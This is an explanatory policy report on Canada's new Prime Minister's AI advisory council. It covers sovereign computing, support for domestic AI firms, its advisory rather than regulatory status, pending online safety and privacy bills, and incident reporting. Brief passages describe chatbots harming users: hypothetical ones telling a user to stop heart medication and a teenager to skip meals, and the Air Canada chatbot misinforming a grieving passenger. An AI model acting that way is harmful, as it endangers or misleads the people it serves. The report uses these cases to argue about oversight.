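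Canada is also pursuing the "partner" part of its build-partner-buy rule. On 30 October it became the 39th country to join Europe's joint supercomputing program, according to EuroHPC JU's *Canada Becomes the 39th Participating State of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking* (2026). This reduces Canada's dependence on any one foreign country, but it would still rely on foreign infrastructure because the shared machines would be in Europe.

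### Why a Canadian address is not Canadian control

Suppose a hospital stores its records in a data centre outside Montreal that belongs to an American cloud company. Canadian privacy law applies to the hospital, but the company has to obey American courts and may run the software from the United States. Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, American authorities can demand data that a company under their jurisdiction controls, even when the servers are in another country. A foreign government could also order the company to suspend service, and the hospital would lose access to its records even though they are stored nearby.

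Encryption solves part of this. If the hospital holds the only keys, the cloud company can hand over the files only in a form the recipient cannot read. But encryption does not prevent a suspension, and AI systems generally need readable data.

A Canadian owner reduces both dangers, but some dependence remains. The owner would still buy its chips from abroad, might license foreign software to run them, and could sell the business to a foreign company a few years later. Anne Pasek, a researcher at Trent University, has made the same basic point, that building data centres in Canada does not by itself establish control (reported in Hislop, 2026, *Carney names AI council to advance Canada's AI strategy*).

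AI for All sets a demanding test by requiring Canadian control as well as Canadian law. The budget is looser because, as Osborne pointed out, it promises "sovereign AI compute" without clearly defining it. She added that Canada has a poor record of keeping the dominant American providers out of such programs.

The Compute Access Fund now uses ownership as a guide, which is easy to check. Canadian ownership is only a preference, however, and a Canadian-owned cloud that runs entirely on licensed American software could presumably benefit from it. A stricter rule might require that the service be able to run for a year if the foreign supplier withdrew. Few providers could meet that rule today, and those that did would probably charge more. The council has been asked to advise on sovereign infrastructure, and defining that term may be the most useful thing it could do, because the definition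 affects who gets money from several programs. ISED could set one rule for a startup testing a shopping app and a much stricter one for military or medical data.

### What a national champion gets

The government wants successful AI companies to stay in Canada as they grow. According to the strategy, nearly 70 percent of Canadian-led startups end up headquartered elsewhere, often because the customers and investors are in the United States.

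The government plans a $500 million Canadian Tech Growth Fund, which could sometimes buy shares in the most promising AI companies. The government may also draw on its new $25 billion sovereign wealth fund, The Logic reported. The national AI institutes get $130 million to turn research into products and companies. The budget also added the Canada Growth Incentive, a tax break for founders and investors meant to respond to a similar American program (McIntyre, 2026, *Tech CEOs and investors get big tax breaks in a Liberal budget*).

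For Canadian AI companies, customers may matter as much as capital. The government intends to act as an "anchor customer", a large and reliable early buyer whose contract helps a company win others. Two $500 million government programs could also increase demand among ordinary businesses. LIFT, run by the Business Development Bank of Canada, helps smaller companies finance AI tools. The other program funds AI adoption and commercialisation through the regional development agencies. As described in the strategy, neither program requires businesses to choose Canadian products, so some of the money may go to foreign suppliers.

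The strategy singles out Cohere, which sells language models to businesses and governments. It describes Canadian foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products depend, as strategic assets. It also praises LawZero, the nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal to develop safer AI. If the government bought shares in a company like Cohere, it would own part of the company, be its customer and write the rules it had to follow. A minister might then hesitate to publish a bad test result that lowered the value of the public's shares.

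The council's advice could affect how widely the government spreads its support. Half a billion dollars could give ten companies $50 million each or a hundred companies $5 million each. The ten companies would have a better chance of competing abroad, but officials would have to guess early which companies would succeed. The council could also recommend conditions, such as repayment if a company moves its headquarters within ten years. This would protect public money but might deter the private investors the fund is supposed to attract.

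### Buying quickly or testing first

Risk, public services and domestic AI capacity are all at issue when the government wants to buy an AI system from a Canadian company that has not yet proved that the system works. In a hypothetical case, a federal department receives 50,000 applications a year for a disability benefit, 40,000 in English and 10,000 in French. A young company in Halifax offers a system that picks out straightforward claims for quick approval and sends the rest to a slower review. The department could sign a contract next month, but full testing would take six months.

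Someone who cares most about opportunity, and so about adoption and better services, would sign. About 25,000 people will apply during those six months, and the new system would get many of them their money sooner.

An adviser focused on sovereignty would also sign, but to help the company. The Halifax firm has salaries to pay and needs a well-known customer, while a large American competitor can easily wait half a year. This adviser might accept a slightly worse product to keep a Canadian supplier in business, and would insist that the data stay on Canadian-controlled infrastructure.

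For the sake of trust, the department should test the system first. Suppose it wrongly sends 3 percent of English applications to the slow pile, but 6 percent of French ones. Over a year, that would delay 1,200 English-speaking and 600 French-speaking applicants and break the promise that government AI will work equally well in both languages. Nobody would notice the problem from a single case, because each applicant would see only their own delay.

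The department could find this fault in a few weeks, rather than waiting six months, by running the system on 1,000 old applications in each language for which officials already know the right answers. It would expect about 30 errors in English and 60 in French, a gap too large to attribute to chance. The department could pay the company for the trial, which would help with the salaries, and agree to use the system on new applications only if the system passed. Security checks and a small live trial could come next.

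But if the system failed, the advisers would disagree again. The sovereignty adviser would advise paying the company to fix the French version and waiting for the fix. The opportunity adviser would advise buying whatever worked soonest, even from the American competitor. The trust adviser would accept either supplier if its system passed the same test. The council could recommend any of these options, but Lightbound and the minister responsible for the benefit would have to decide, and Pichette's organisation would probably handle the purchase.

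## Why the council is an adviser and not a regulator

Carney gave the council subjects to advise on, but "responsible ministers and departments will remain accountable for policy decisions and implementation", according to the Prime Minister of Canada's release. The council's small support team in the Privy Council Office probably prepares papers, arranges meetings and passes advice to the right officials. Searches up to early December 2026 found no figure for the team's size or budget.

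### Who answers for bad advice

Ministers are accountable mainly through Parliament. MPs question them in the House of Commons, and committees call them to explain their decisions. The Prime Minister can also dismiss them. Departments are accountable in a narrower sense. Their senior officials explain to committees how they ran a program and spent its money, but leave the minister to defend the policy.

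Suppose the council recommended that the government guarantee the computing contracts of ten startups, and François-Philippe Champagne, the finance minister, agreed. Three years later, six of the startups fail and taxpayers owe $80 million for computers that nobody uses. Opposition MPs would demand an explanation from Champagne or his successor. The minister could reply that eminent experts had recommended the guarantee, which might help politically, but responsibility would not shift to the council, because Champagne had been free to refuse.

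The council's members would have less to fear. Carney could replace them, and a House committee could call them as witnesses, but they could truthfully answer that they had decided nothing. The committee could compel most of them to appear, though its summons has no force outside Canada, where Gillian Hadfield works. It could only invite Senator Thomas Pitfield, because the House has no power over senators.

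This system works less well when the advice is secret. If the members had privately warned Champagne against the guarantee and he had ignored them, MPs might never find out.

### Testing the council against a real regulator

Unlike the council, the Digital Safety Commission proposed in Bill C-34 would be a regulator. Fasken's *Government of Canada introduces the Safe Social Media Act* (2026) describes its enforcement powers.

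| Mark of a regulator | The council | The proposed Digital Safety Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Founding statute | None | Digital Safety Commission of Canada Act |
| Makes binding rules | No | Yes, including many details of the online safety rules |
| Grants licences | No | No general licensing found, but it could exempt platforms from the ban on accounts for under-16s |
| Demands information | No | Giving false or misleading statements would be an offence |
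| Inspects | No | Yes, and obstructing an inspector would be an offence |
| Gives orders | No | Yes, and disobeying one would be an offence |
| Can lead to fines | No | Up to $20 million or 5 percent of global revenue, whichever is greater, on conviction for the most serious offences |
| Courts review its decisions | Usually nothing to review | Yes, under the general law on federal bodies |

Most of the other answers follow from the council having no statute. In Canada, an official can't enter a company's offices or fine it unless a law gives that power. Acts of Parliament are published, so the "No" answers are much more certain than anything outsiders can say about the council's meetings or its members' terms. The council could well have terms of reference that it hasn't published.

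The council's lack of power to demand information may matter most in practice. If its members wanted to know how often a chatbot had encouraged users to harm themselves, they could ask the company for its internal test results. The company could refuse, send a flattering summary or take six months to reply, and the council could do nothing about it. Regulators also receive incomplete answers, but they can send an inspector or threaten a penalty.

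The council also differs from a regulator in how courts treat its work. The Federal Court can overturn a federal regulator's decision if it was unreasonable or if the regulator treated someone unfairly, so a careful regulator hears the affected company's side and gives reasons for its decision. Advice normally doesn't change anyone's legal rights, so a judge has nothing to overturn. If a company lost a contract because a minister followed the council's advice, it would have to challenge the minister's decision.

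### What an order in council would change

The federal government can appoint people to federal bodies by order in council, a formal decision that the Governor General makes on the advice of cabinet. The searches found no such order for the council, and the Prime Minister does not need a legal instrument to seek advice from its 13 members. ISED's web page *Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence*, which also covers the newer bodies, describes the council only as advising.

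If an order exists or appears later, it could set the members' pay and length of service, name a chair, and perhaps subject the members to stricter ethics rules. It would also make the council a little more durable, because a later government would probably need another order to change those terms.

An ordinary order could not give the council power to fine companies or search their offices. The Inquiries Act is a partial exception, because it lets cabinet appoint commissioners by order and allow them to summon witnesses and require documents. Canada sets up many of its public inquiries this way, but even these end in recommendations, and nothing in the announcement suggests that Carney used the act.

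### Who can bind AI companies now

Canada has no general AI law, but older laws still apply when a company uses AI.

| Field | Main enforcers | How it can apply to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Privacy Commissioner of Canada and provincial counterparts | A company trains a model on personal information without consent |
| Competition | Competition Bureau, Competition Tribunal and courts | A company advertises a chatbot as safe for children without properly testing it |
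| Consumer protection | Mainly provincial offices and courts | A seller's chatbot misleads a customer about a refund |
| Human rights | Federal and provincial commissions and tribunals | A bank's lending model disadvantages applicants of one ethnic group |
| Medical devices | Health Canada | A company sells software that diagnoses disease |
| Automated decisions in government | Treasury Board and its secretariat | A department uses AI to sort benefit claims |

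These enforcers have very different powers. Health Canada can keep risky medical software off the market by refusing a licence. The Competition Tribunal can order penalties of $10 million or more for misleading advertising. The Canadian Human Rights Tribunal can order an employer or service provider to compensate a victim and change its practices, but it covers only federally regulated organisations such as banks, airlines and the federal government. Provincial bodies deal with most other employers, landlords and shops.

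Federal privacy enforcement is weak. In a post on the new privacy bill, Geist (2026) noted that critics had complained for years about the lack of order-making powers and serious penalties. In 2021, for example, the federal privacy commissioner and those of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta concluded that Clearview AI had broken Canadian privacy law. The American company had collected billions of photographs from the internet for a face-recognition service that it sold to police. The federal commissioner could only recommend that it stop and delete the images, and the company disagreed. The three provinces had stronger laws and issued binding orders. Quebec has since added fines of up to $25 million or 4 percent of worldwide revenue.

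Old laws can also work well against new technology. An Air Canada chatbot once gave a grieving passenger wrong information about discounted fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but in 2024 a British Columbia tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about $800. The passenger won under the ordinary rules on misleading a customer, without needing an AI law.

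The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that oversees management of the public service, sets the rules closest to AI regulation. Under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a department must assess the risk of a system before using it to make or help make decisions about people. Riskier systems carry more requirements, and at the higher risk levels a person must make the final decision. A tool that sorted disability claims into fast and slow piles would need such an assessment. But the directive binds only the department, so the company that built the tool could still sell an untested version to a private insurer.

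Most of these laws also depend on someone noticing harm and complaining. A job applicant unfairly rejected by an AI tool may never learn that the company used one. When the Government of Canada (2026) introduced Bill C-34, it conceded that laws exist to respond to harm but that very little requires online services to prevent it.

### The law that died in 2025

The previous government tried to fill this gap with the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), the third part of Bill C-27, which it introduced in June 2022. The other two parts would have replaced the private-sector privacy law and set up a privacy tribunal, according to Gowling WLG's *Ottawa tables long awaited federal privacy reform legislation*.

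AIDA dealt mainly with "high-impact" systems, a category the bill left for later regulations to define. A company responsible for such a system would have had to identify and reduce risks of harm and bias, monitor whether its measures worked, and publish a plain description of the system. If the system caused material harm, or was likely to, the company would have had to notify the minister.

Under AIDA, the minister could have demanded records, ordered an audit, and made a company stop using a system that created a serious risk of imminent harm. The worst offences would have carried fines of up to $25 million or 5 percent of global revenue. AIDA provided for an AI and Data Commissioner, who would have been an official in the minister's department rather than an independent regulator. One of the critics' main objections was that the same minister would have both promoted the AI industry and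 regulated it.

Bill C-27 died in committee on 6 January 2025, when the prorogation of Parliament ended all unfinished government bills. According to Legal 500's *Canada tables Bill C-36*, this left Canada without specific and broad federal AI regulation.

In September 2025, Solomon said that the government planned new privacy legislation but would not revive AIDA wholesale (Hemmadi, 2025, *Canada launches a new task force to update its AI strategy*). That left room to bring back parts of it. So far the government has included chatbots in the online safety bill, but Gowling WLG found nothing like AIDA in the new privacy bill. There would still be no AI-specific law for employers who use AI to choose staff or lenders who use it to assess borrowers.

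### Where the new bills stand

AI for All promised an online safety law and a privacy law, and both are still bills. The online safety bill was introduced on 10 June (Parliament of Canada, *C-34, 45th Parliament, 1st session*, 2026). MPs began the second reading debate, on the bill's general principle, on 21 October (Geist, *Regulator First, Rules Later*, 2026). The Heritage committee then planned at least 16 hours of hearings from mid-November. Marc Miller, the minister responsible, appeared before the committee on 1 December, and MediaPolicy.ca expects amendments. After the committee stage, the bill still needs a final vote in the House and Senate approval.

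Bill C-34 would give regulated services legal duties to act responsibly and to design their products with children in mind. The Government of Canada justifies these duties in *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act* by arguing that companies design the systems that spread harmful content and should be responsible for the risks.

The duties are still vague. In *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, Geist (2026) counted 50 key decisions that the bill leaves for later, 19 to cabinet and 31 to the Commission. They include which platforms the bill covers and which safety features those platforms must build. When MPs asked how a platform could earn an exemption from the age ban, Miller said that the regulator would write the guidelines. Leaving technical details to the regulator is reasonable, but Parliament would have to approve the ban without knowing how a company could be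 exempted from it.

The privacy bill, C-36, has made less visible progress. A July copy of Parliament of Canada's *C-36, 45th Parliament, 1st session* (2026) lists it at second reading with no debate yet. *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns* (Rijo, 2026) reports that on 19 September the bill was still waiting for the fall session. No record of a later stage was found.

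Bill C-36 would turn the regulator in C-34 into a larger Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission. The campaign group OpenMedia objects that this takes private-sector cases away from the independent Privacy Commissioner. Its *Fix Bill C-36* argues that cabinet would appoint the new body, which would report to Solomon, the minister also responsible for attracting AI investment. Gowling WLG describes the commission as an independent regulator. Both descriptions can be accurate, since a body can decide cases without a minister's instructions even if cabinet chooses its members. Giving a body legal powers therefore does not settle whether it is independent.

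The searches found no bill that would regulate AI as a whole. A privacy lawyer writing on privacylawyer.ca (2026) fully expects one and thinks the same commission will probably oversee it.

### Following one recommendation into law

Suppose a company in Vancouver learns that its chatbot told a user to stop taking heart medication and that the user ended up in hospital. It sold the chatbot as a general assistant, so the rules for medical devices probably don't apply. The company fixes the fault and tells nobody. Five other companies have built products on the same model and don't know about the danger.

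The council could recommend compulsory reporting of serious AI incidents. Companies would have 72 hours to report a death, a serious injury or a major security failure to a federal body, which would then warn others. Banks, airlines and makers of medical devices already have various reporting duties, and AIDA contained one for high-impact systems. In AI for All, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada says that "monitoring and reporting on AI incidents" helps people make informed choices, but it does not include a reporting duty among the strategy's key actions.

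The council's members first have to agree on what to recommend about reporting. An investor might worry that reports would leak and ruin a young company, while a safety researcher might want reports to include near misses. If they can't agree, the council could drop the idea or recommend only that the government "consider" reporting, which a minister could do without requiring any reports.

The PCO team would then presumably write up the proposal, brief the Prime Minister's advisers and send it to the departments concerned. No published rule requires the team to forward a recommendation. Carney's interest could give the proposal higher priority, but without his interest it might not advance.

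A minister has to adopt the proposal next, and several could take responsibility for it or avoid it. Solomon is responsible for AI, Miller for the online safety bill, and the health minister for medical products. *Solomon's Choice*, a column by law professor Geist about the new AI portfolio, warned that "shared responsibility" often causes long delays while officials seek consensus and protect their turf. Solomon could also stop the proposal by choosing a weaker version, such as a voluntary reporting form at the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute.

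If Solomon wants a law, he takes a written proposal to cabinet. His officials have to estimate the cost, consult other departments and probably talk to companies. Mélanie Joly, the industry minister, might object that small firms can't afford to comply, or Champagne might refuse to pay for the staff who would read the reports. Cabinet could say no, or approve the idea in principle but give it no time in Parliament.

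Government lawyers then draft a bill. The online safety bill may be a shortcut because the Heritage committee can still amend it, but any amendment would have to stay within the scope MPs approved at second reading. Reports about chatbots might fit. Reports about hiring software or an AI system in a power station almost certainly would not. The council would also have to move quickly, since the committee has already heard from the minister.

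A separate bill would have to pass both the House and the Senate. MPs could defeat it, weaken it or run out of time. Two of Canada's privacy reform bills ran out of time without losing a final vote. Bill C-11 died in August 2021 because of an election, and Bill C-27 died after more than two and a half years because Parliament was prorogued.

Even if the bill passed, its hardest term, "incident", would still need a definition. If it meant only harm that had already happened, OpenAI would not have had to report its ban on the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account. If it included every account a company closed over violent content, the enforcer might receive thousands of reports a week and miss the important one. Cabinet or the enforcer would probably settle the definition in regulations, after publishing a draft and inviting comments.

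If the government chose the new commission as the enforcer, someone would first have to appoint its members, hire investigators and build a secure system for reports. Geist (2026) explained that the privacy law will likely have to wait until about 2030 because of the many steps built into Bill C-36, and a reporting law that relied on the same commission could face a similar delay. Even then, a company could challenge the law in court. Geist told the committee that France's Constitutional Council struck down the core of a social media age ban in August 2026.

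Ministers could do part of this sooner, without Parliament. The Treasury Board could tell departments to report failures of their own AI systems, and federal buyers could write the 72-hour rule into new contracts. The contract rule would cover the Vancouver chatbot only if the company sold it to the government.

### Whether advice is enough

The slowness of lawmaking is also the best argument for having an adviser. Carney could create the council with an announcement, while a regulator covering the same subjects would need a bill, a budget and several years. If AI agents made a 72-hour deadline seem far too long, the council could change its advice at its next meeting, whereas a binding rule would have to be amended by Parliament or cabinet.

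Private advice can also be franker. A member might tell Carney that a famous Canadian company is close to failure or that one of his programs is wasting money, but probably wouldn't say so at a public hearing. Federal access-to-information law lets departments withhold many records of advice for 20 years, which protects both members who give honest advice and ministers who ignore it.

The council's membership is also a good reason not to give it more power. Its members include investors and company founders as well as researchers, so if the council could fine AI companies, some members would be judging their own investments or their competitors.

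Some critics of regulation say Canada should avoid binding AI rules for now. Geist called the previous government's AI legislation ill-considered and argued that the rush to regulate a young industry had begun to look damaging. He thought Canada could lose companies and capital to the United States if it followed the European Union's strict model. But he also thought that copying the lighter American approach could leave Canada without an effective response to real harm.

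The columnist Andrew Coyne told Hislop that competition can push technology companies to release products before they have adequate safeguards, and that relying on the owners' goodwill is not enough. A company that tests for an extra three months may lose customers to one that doesn't. Advice can't fix this because the careless company can ignore it, but a binding rule would delay both companies equally.

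Francine Berman, a computer scientist, compared digital systems with cars, which became safer through better design, regulation and public pressure. The comparison supports regulation, but car safety took decades to improve, and an AI model may be out of date within a year. A law that gave companies a general duty and let a regulator update the tests would last longer than one that named specific tests, but it would create the uncertainty that Geist criticises in Bill C-34.

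Either side's argument allows Canada to have both an adviser and a regulator. Health Canada, for example, uses outside expert panels and still makes binding decisions about medicines. The council could similarly advise ministers now and the new commission later. Its advisory status becomes a problem for public safety if ministers treat asking for advice as a substitute for legislation. The clearest sign of that would be a recommendation for a binding rule that ministers neither turn into a bill nor publicly reject.

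## The Prime Minister's "active role" and the "all of government" approach

Because the council has no powers, its influence depends on who listens to it. On 5 October, three days after the launch, the PMO told reporters that Carney would "play an active role in setting the council's agenda" because government action "must match the speed of AI", according to The Canadian Press' *Carney will play active role in AI advisory council* (2026). The PMO said he would focus particularly on subjects where departments' mandates overlap.

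### What Carney has promised to do

Carney's "active role" is to help set the council's agenda, which means he helps choose which subjects it discusses and which come first. The PMO did not say how much influence he has over the agenda or who else sets it.

The French report, Karadeglija's *Le premier ministre jouera un «rôle actif»* (2026), suggests a broader role than drawing up a list for each meeting. It says Carney will help with "la définition des priorités" (setting priorities), which could mean choosing themes for a whole year. But those words are the news agency's paraphrase, so they are weak evidence of what the PMO meant.

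A prime minister could be active in several other ways that the PMO did not mention.

| Activity | In the PMO's statement? | Other published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the subjects | Yes, perhaps with others | None found |
| Chairing the meetings | No | No chair in the list of members |
| Attending the meetings | No | None found |
| Choosing the members | No | Carney announced them at the launch |
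| Writing the conclusions | No | The launch release promises "independent" advice |
| Acting on the advice | No | Decisions stay with ministers and departments |

Carney very probably approved the members, since he announced them and the council bears his title. It is less clear whether he chairs it. Whoever runs a meeting decides when to cut off an argument and how to sum up a disagreement, so a prime minister who chairs the council would have much more influence than one who only suggests topics.

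The PMO's statement does not specify how involved Carney will be in his "active role." He could approve a list drafted by his staff and never meet the members as a group, or he could attend every meeting and question Yoshua Bengio at length about the dangers of a new model.

Letting the person who wants the advice choose the questions can help ensure that it arrives in time. Carney knows what cabinet will discuss next and can ask for advice while it is still useful. Advisers who pick their own subjects may finish even an excellent paper after cabinet has made its decision.

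The council may never discuss a subject the Prime Minister leaves off the agenda. If members wanted to warn him about AI-assisted cyberattacks, but his office had filled the next two meetings with data centres and business adoption, no published rule would let them add an item. Agenda-setting also affects the council's independence, because whoever chooses the questions has some influence over the advice.

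The PMO presented the active role as a response to the speed of AI, and it would help with some delays. If two departments had spent six months arguing over who should handle a problem, both would have to prepare a position once the Prime Minister put it on the agenda. But Carney can't use the council's agenda to get a bill through the Senate or build a supercomputer before 2031. Most of the long delays in Canadian AI policy have been of that kind, so setting the agenda would fall far short of matching "the speed of AI."

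### What "all of government" means here

An all-of-government approach handles a subject across all departments together instead of one ministry at a time. In The Canadian Press' *Prime Minister Mark Carney to take 'active role'* (2026), a shorter first version of the story, a PMO spokesperson used the phrase to describe how the council will advise on AI. The council can advise on the whole federal government, but the PMO did not announce a new way of running departments, and each department keeps its own minister, budget and legal duties.

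AI used to be easier to leave to separate departments. According to the Government of Canada's *AI Strategy for the Federal Public Service 2025-2027*, departments have used AI for decades, but the early systems, many of them built in-house, typically did one specific job and were used only by specialists. Software companies now include generative AI, which produces text and images, in ordinary commercial products. The fisheries and immigration departments may get the same AI assistant in the same software update, and both then face the same questions about privacy and the quality of the assistant's French.

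Responsibility for the government's own use of AI has also shifted. In May 2024, Anita Anand, then president of the Treasury Board, gathered academics and think-tank researchers in Gatineau, Quebec, to ask how to write a strategy for it (Reevely, 2024, *Wanted*). The innovation minister was in charge of the AI bill then before Parliament. Eighteen months later, the PMO confirmed plans for a government-wide AI system (Reevely, 2025, *Feds will work with private sector on new government-wide AI tool*), although the government's own experts had warned against using AI for its own sake. Joël Lightbound's new organisation, Digital Transformation Canada, has since taken on much of the technology work.

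Research Money's *AI is not a sector* argues that this should be treated as a problem in itself. It says productivity will rise when organisations build AI into everyday operations such as hospital triage, procurement and taxation, and that general enthusiasm for the technology won't achieve this. But those operations belong to many different owners. The article finds that AI, unlike a bridge, has fragmented ownership, unclear mandates and overlapping jurisdictions, which a centre of expertise and some ethics boards would not fix.

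### One chatbot, six authorities

Suppose a 14-year-old girl in Winnipeg spends three hours every evening talking to an AI companion, a chatbot designed to behave like a friend. An American company runs it, advertises it as good for lonely teenagers and keeps every conversation. One night the chatbot encourages her to skip meals. Her parents complain to their MP, who tries to find out which part of the government should deal with it:

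- **Marc Miller** would probably come first, because his online safety bill deals with how companies design products that children use.
- **Evan Solomon** is responsible for the privacy bill, and so for the rules on what the company may do with her conversations. He is also responsible for the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute, which could test how the chatbot talks to children about food.
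- **Health Canada** might have a say if the company claims that its product treats depression or an eating disorder, because the software could then count as a medical device.
- **The Competition Bureau** could investigate if the company had no evidence for its advertising.
- **Dominic LeBlanc**, the minister for Canada-U.S. trade, would want to know how Washington might react to new rules for an American company. In June 2025 the government dropped its tax on large digital companies after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.
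- **Manitoba** runs her school and most of the health services she might need. The council can suggest that Ottawa work with the province, but "all of government" covers only the federal government.

Each of these authorities could do its own job well and still get in another's way. Suppose the girl regrets what she told the chatbot and asks the company to delete it all, as the privacy bill would give her the right to do. A safety investigator would need those same conversations to find out what the chatbot said about food. Deleting them immediately would destroy the evidence, but keeping everyone's conversations in case of an investigation would create a large store of teenagers' secrets that a hacker could steal.

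Age checks cause a similar conflict. The company can't treat a 14-year-old differently from an adult unless it knows her age, and the obvious ways to find out are to ask for an identity document or scan her face. Safety officials would want a reliable check, while privacy officials would prefer that the company never collect such data.

The single commission planned for both bills could weigh safety against privacy in each case. But it doesn't exist yet, and other bodies would still handle medical claims, most advertising and trade.

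The council could be useful sooner. It might advise Miller and Solomon together that companies should keep a child's deleted conversations locked for 90 days, accessible only to an investigator with legal authority, and then destroy them. It might also suggest that an outside service check the girl's age and tell the company only that she is under 16. A company could still mishandle the locked files, and teenagers can borrow an older sister's account. But each idea is meant to address both ministers' concerns, which neither department has much reason to do alone.

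Consulting everybody also takes time, as Michael Geist warned about "shared responsibility" for AI. The PMO's promises of speed and broad consultation therefore conflict unless someone can settle disputes between ministers, and Carney is best placed to do that.

### Advising across departments and coordinating them

The council can't settle such an argument, but cabinet committees and the PCO exist for that purpose. A cabinet committee is a group of ministers who work through a subject on behalf of the whole cabinet. They can negotiate a decision and, once cabinet confirms it, expect their colleagues to follow it. PCO officials support that work by briefing the Prime Minister, bringing together senior people from different departments and later checking whether they did what cabinet decided.

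The 90-day rule shows the difference. The council could propose it and explain why 90 days is better than 30. A cabinet committee could adopt it, perhaps after Miller conceded something else that Solomon wanted. PCO officials could then ask both departments for draft wording by the end of the month, and follow up if it did not arrive. The council would have no further role unless Carney asked its members to look at the draft.

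The council's support team is inside the Privy Council Office, so a good proposal would already be close to the centre of government. Jody Thomas, the former national security adviser, and Thomas Pitfield, Carney's former principal secretary, also know from experience how the centre gets departments to cooperate. But the Prime Minister gave the team only the task of supporting the council, and no published document gives its staff authority to follow up with departments about AI.

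### Two precedents

The government had already tried to manage AI from the centre by appointing an official. In July 2024, Mark Schaan became deputy secretary to the cabinet for artificial intelligence, a new position in the PCO (Hemmadi, 2024, *Innovation department's top AI official elevated to new role in Privy Council*). At ISED, Schaan had managed Bill C-27, which contained the proposed AI law, and Canada's part in international AI work. Many deputy secretaries deal with the mechanics of government, but the Liberals had also appointed some for subjects that span departments, such as clean growth and emergency preparedness. Hemmadi interpreted Schaan's appointment as a sign that they now saw AI as another such subject.

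The other precedent concerns trade rather than AI. In April 2026 Carney reorganised a group of outside trade advisers as the Advisory Committee on Canada-U.S. Economic Relations. *Carney reshapes Canada-U.S. advisory committee* (Baxter, 2026) reports that LeBlanc chairs it and that Carney said it would advise him, LeBlanc and the negotiating team before the review of the North American trade agreement. Global News listed 25 members besides LeBlanc, including the heads of the Bank of Montreal and Canadian National Railway, two union leaders and former Conservative leader Erin O'Toole.

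| | The council | PCO deputy secretary for AI | Canada-U.S. committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads | No chair found | A senior public servant | The trade minister |
| Who does the work | 12 appointed members and one ex officio member | Public servants | 25 outside members |
| Who gets the advice | The government, with Carney helping to set the agenda | The Prime Minister and cabinet | Carney, LeBlanc and the negotiators |
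| Deadline | None found | None; a continuing job | Review of the trade agreement in mid-2026 |
| First meeting | No record found | Does not apply | Planned for six days after the announcement |

Schaan's position was better suited to coordination than the council is, because a full-time official has time to call departments, compare their drafts and find contradictions, while a company founder or a professor in Baltimore who attends a few meetings a year does not. The council's advantage is its outside knowledge. Michelle Zatlyn, for example, co-founded the internet company Cloudflare and has presumably seen more cyberattacks than most officials.

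Even a well-placed official has limited influence, though. Bill C-27 died about six months after Schaan's appointment, and better coordination between departments could not have prevented that.

The trade committee has clearer lines of responsibility because its chair is also the minister who will use its advice. A member with a warning about steel tariffs knows whom to tell. The committee also had a specific event to prepare for, and the government announced the date of its first meeting. These features don't guarantee results. Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader, called the committee "great" but told reporters that "what we need is action", a criticism that could apply to any advisory body.

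Carney could have copied this model and asked Solomon to chair the council. A fair argument for involving the Prime Minister is that AI, unlike trade with the United States, has no obvious lead minister. Miller, Lightbound and the health minister might treat a council under Solomon as an extension of his department and pay it little attention. But LeBlanc's committee also covers "all aspects" of the economic relationship, which touches farming, energy, transport and culture, and a minister still runs it. Carney could set the council's priorities and leave the chair to Solomon or someone else.

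### Is it good to be close to the Prime Minister?

The main benefit of the Prime Minister's active role is access to him. Advice to Solomon is valuable if he can act on it alone, but on hospitals, trade or government purchasing, he has to persuade colleagues who have their own plans for their budgets. Carney chose those colleagues and can replace them. If he asks at a cabinet meeting why nobody has settled the rules on children's conversations, their officials will probably start work right away.

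Carney can already settle any dispute between his ministers without the council, with the PCO to brief him. But he lacks technical knowledge, and the council's value in a dispute is mostly that it can supply some, making him harder to mislead. If officials told him that reliable age checks were impossible without face scans, Bengio or Gillian Hadfield could tell him whether that was true.

Carney could also be too willing to settle disputes. If ministers learn that he will decide every disagreement about AI, they will have less reason to compromise, and he will get more disagreements than he has time for. He would do better to save the council's agenda for a few conflicts that ministers have already tried to resolve.

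The arrangement's weak point is the Prime Minister's time. Even if Carney gave the council two hours every two months, it would have only 12 hours of his attention a year, in competition with trade talks, the budget and emergencies. His record so far suggests real interest. He announced when the strategy would appear (Narcity, *National artificial intelligence strategy to be released next week, Carney says*), and he launched both the strategy and the council himself. But his interest can fade, and a successor may not share it.

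The trade committee shows what can happen when the prime minister changes. Justin Trudeau created the original version in January 2025. When Carney revived it 15 months later, he renamed it, added more chief executives and dropped several members, including former Alberta premier Rachel Notley. A new prime minister could do the same to the AI council, or simply stop setting its agenda. But Carney revived the trade committee because he had a use for it, so an advisory body can outlast its founder if its subject stays urgent, as AI almost certainly will.

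The other common worry about such bodies is confusion over who is in charge, which in this case concerns Solomon's role. The PMO's spokesperson tried to separate the roles by saying that the older Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence, at ISED, is more focused on technical advice to the minister. It would be sensible for Solomon to handle the details and Carney the big questions that cross departments. But on paper both councils advise on strategy, since ISED describes the older one as giving "strategic advice" to both the minister and the Government of Canada on AI policy, governance and adoption.

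Because of the overlap, a company that had failed to persuade Solomon to change the rules for the Compute Access Fund, for example, might approach a council member next, hoping that the subject would reach Carney. Solomon might also delay a decision until he knew what the council was going to tell Carney, which would slow the government down even though the council is meant to help it keep up with AI.

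Carney could prevent most of this with little effort. He could invite Solomon to the meetings, or at least send him the advice the same day. He could also have his staff put a minister's name and a reply date beside each agenda item, so that members, departments and any company with a complaint would know who would decide.

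## The other federal AI advisory bodies and what became of their advice

Counting the council, the federal government now has five AI advisory bodies. A sixth, the AI Strategy Task Force, finished its work this year.

| Body | Started | Advises | Subject | Length of life | Published records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence | 2019; new membership in March 2025 | The innovation minister and the government | AI policy in general | No end date; two-year terms | Terms of reference, biographies, meeting summaries up to June 2025 |
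| Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group | March 2025 | The government and the Canadian AI Safety Institute | Technical risks | No end date found | Launch release; no summaries found |
| AI Strategy Task Force | September 2025 | Solomon | The new national strategy | Finished after the June 2026 launch | 32 reports and a government summary |
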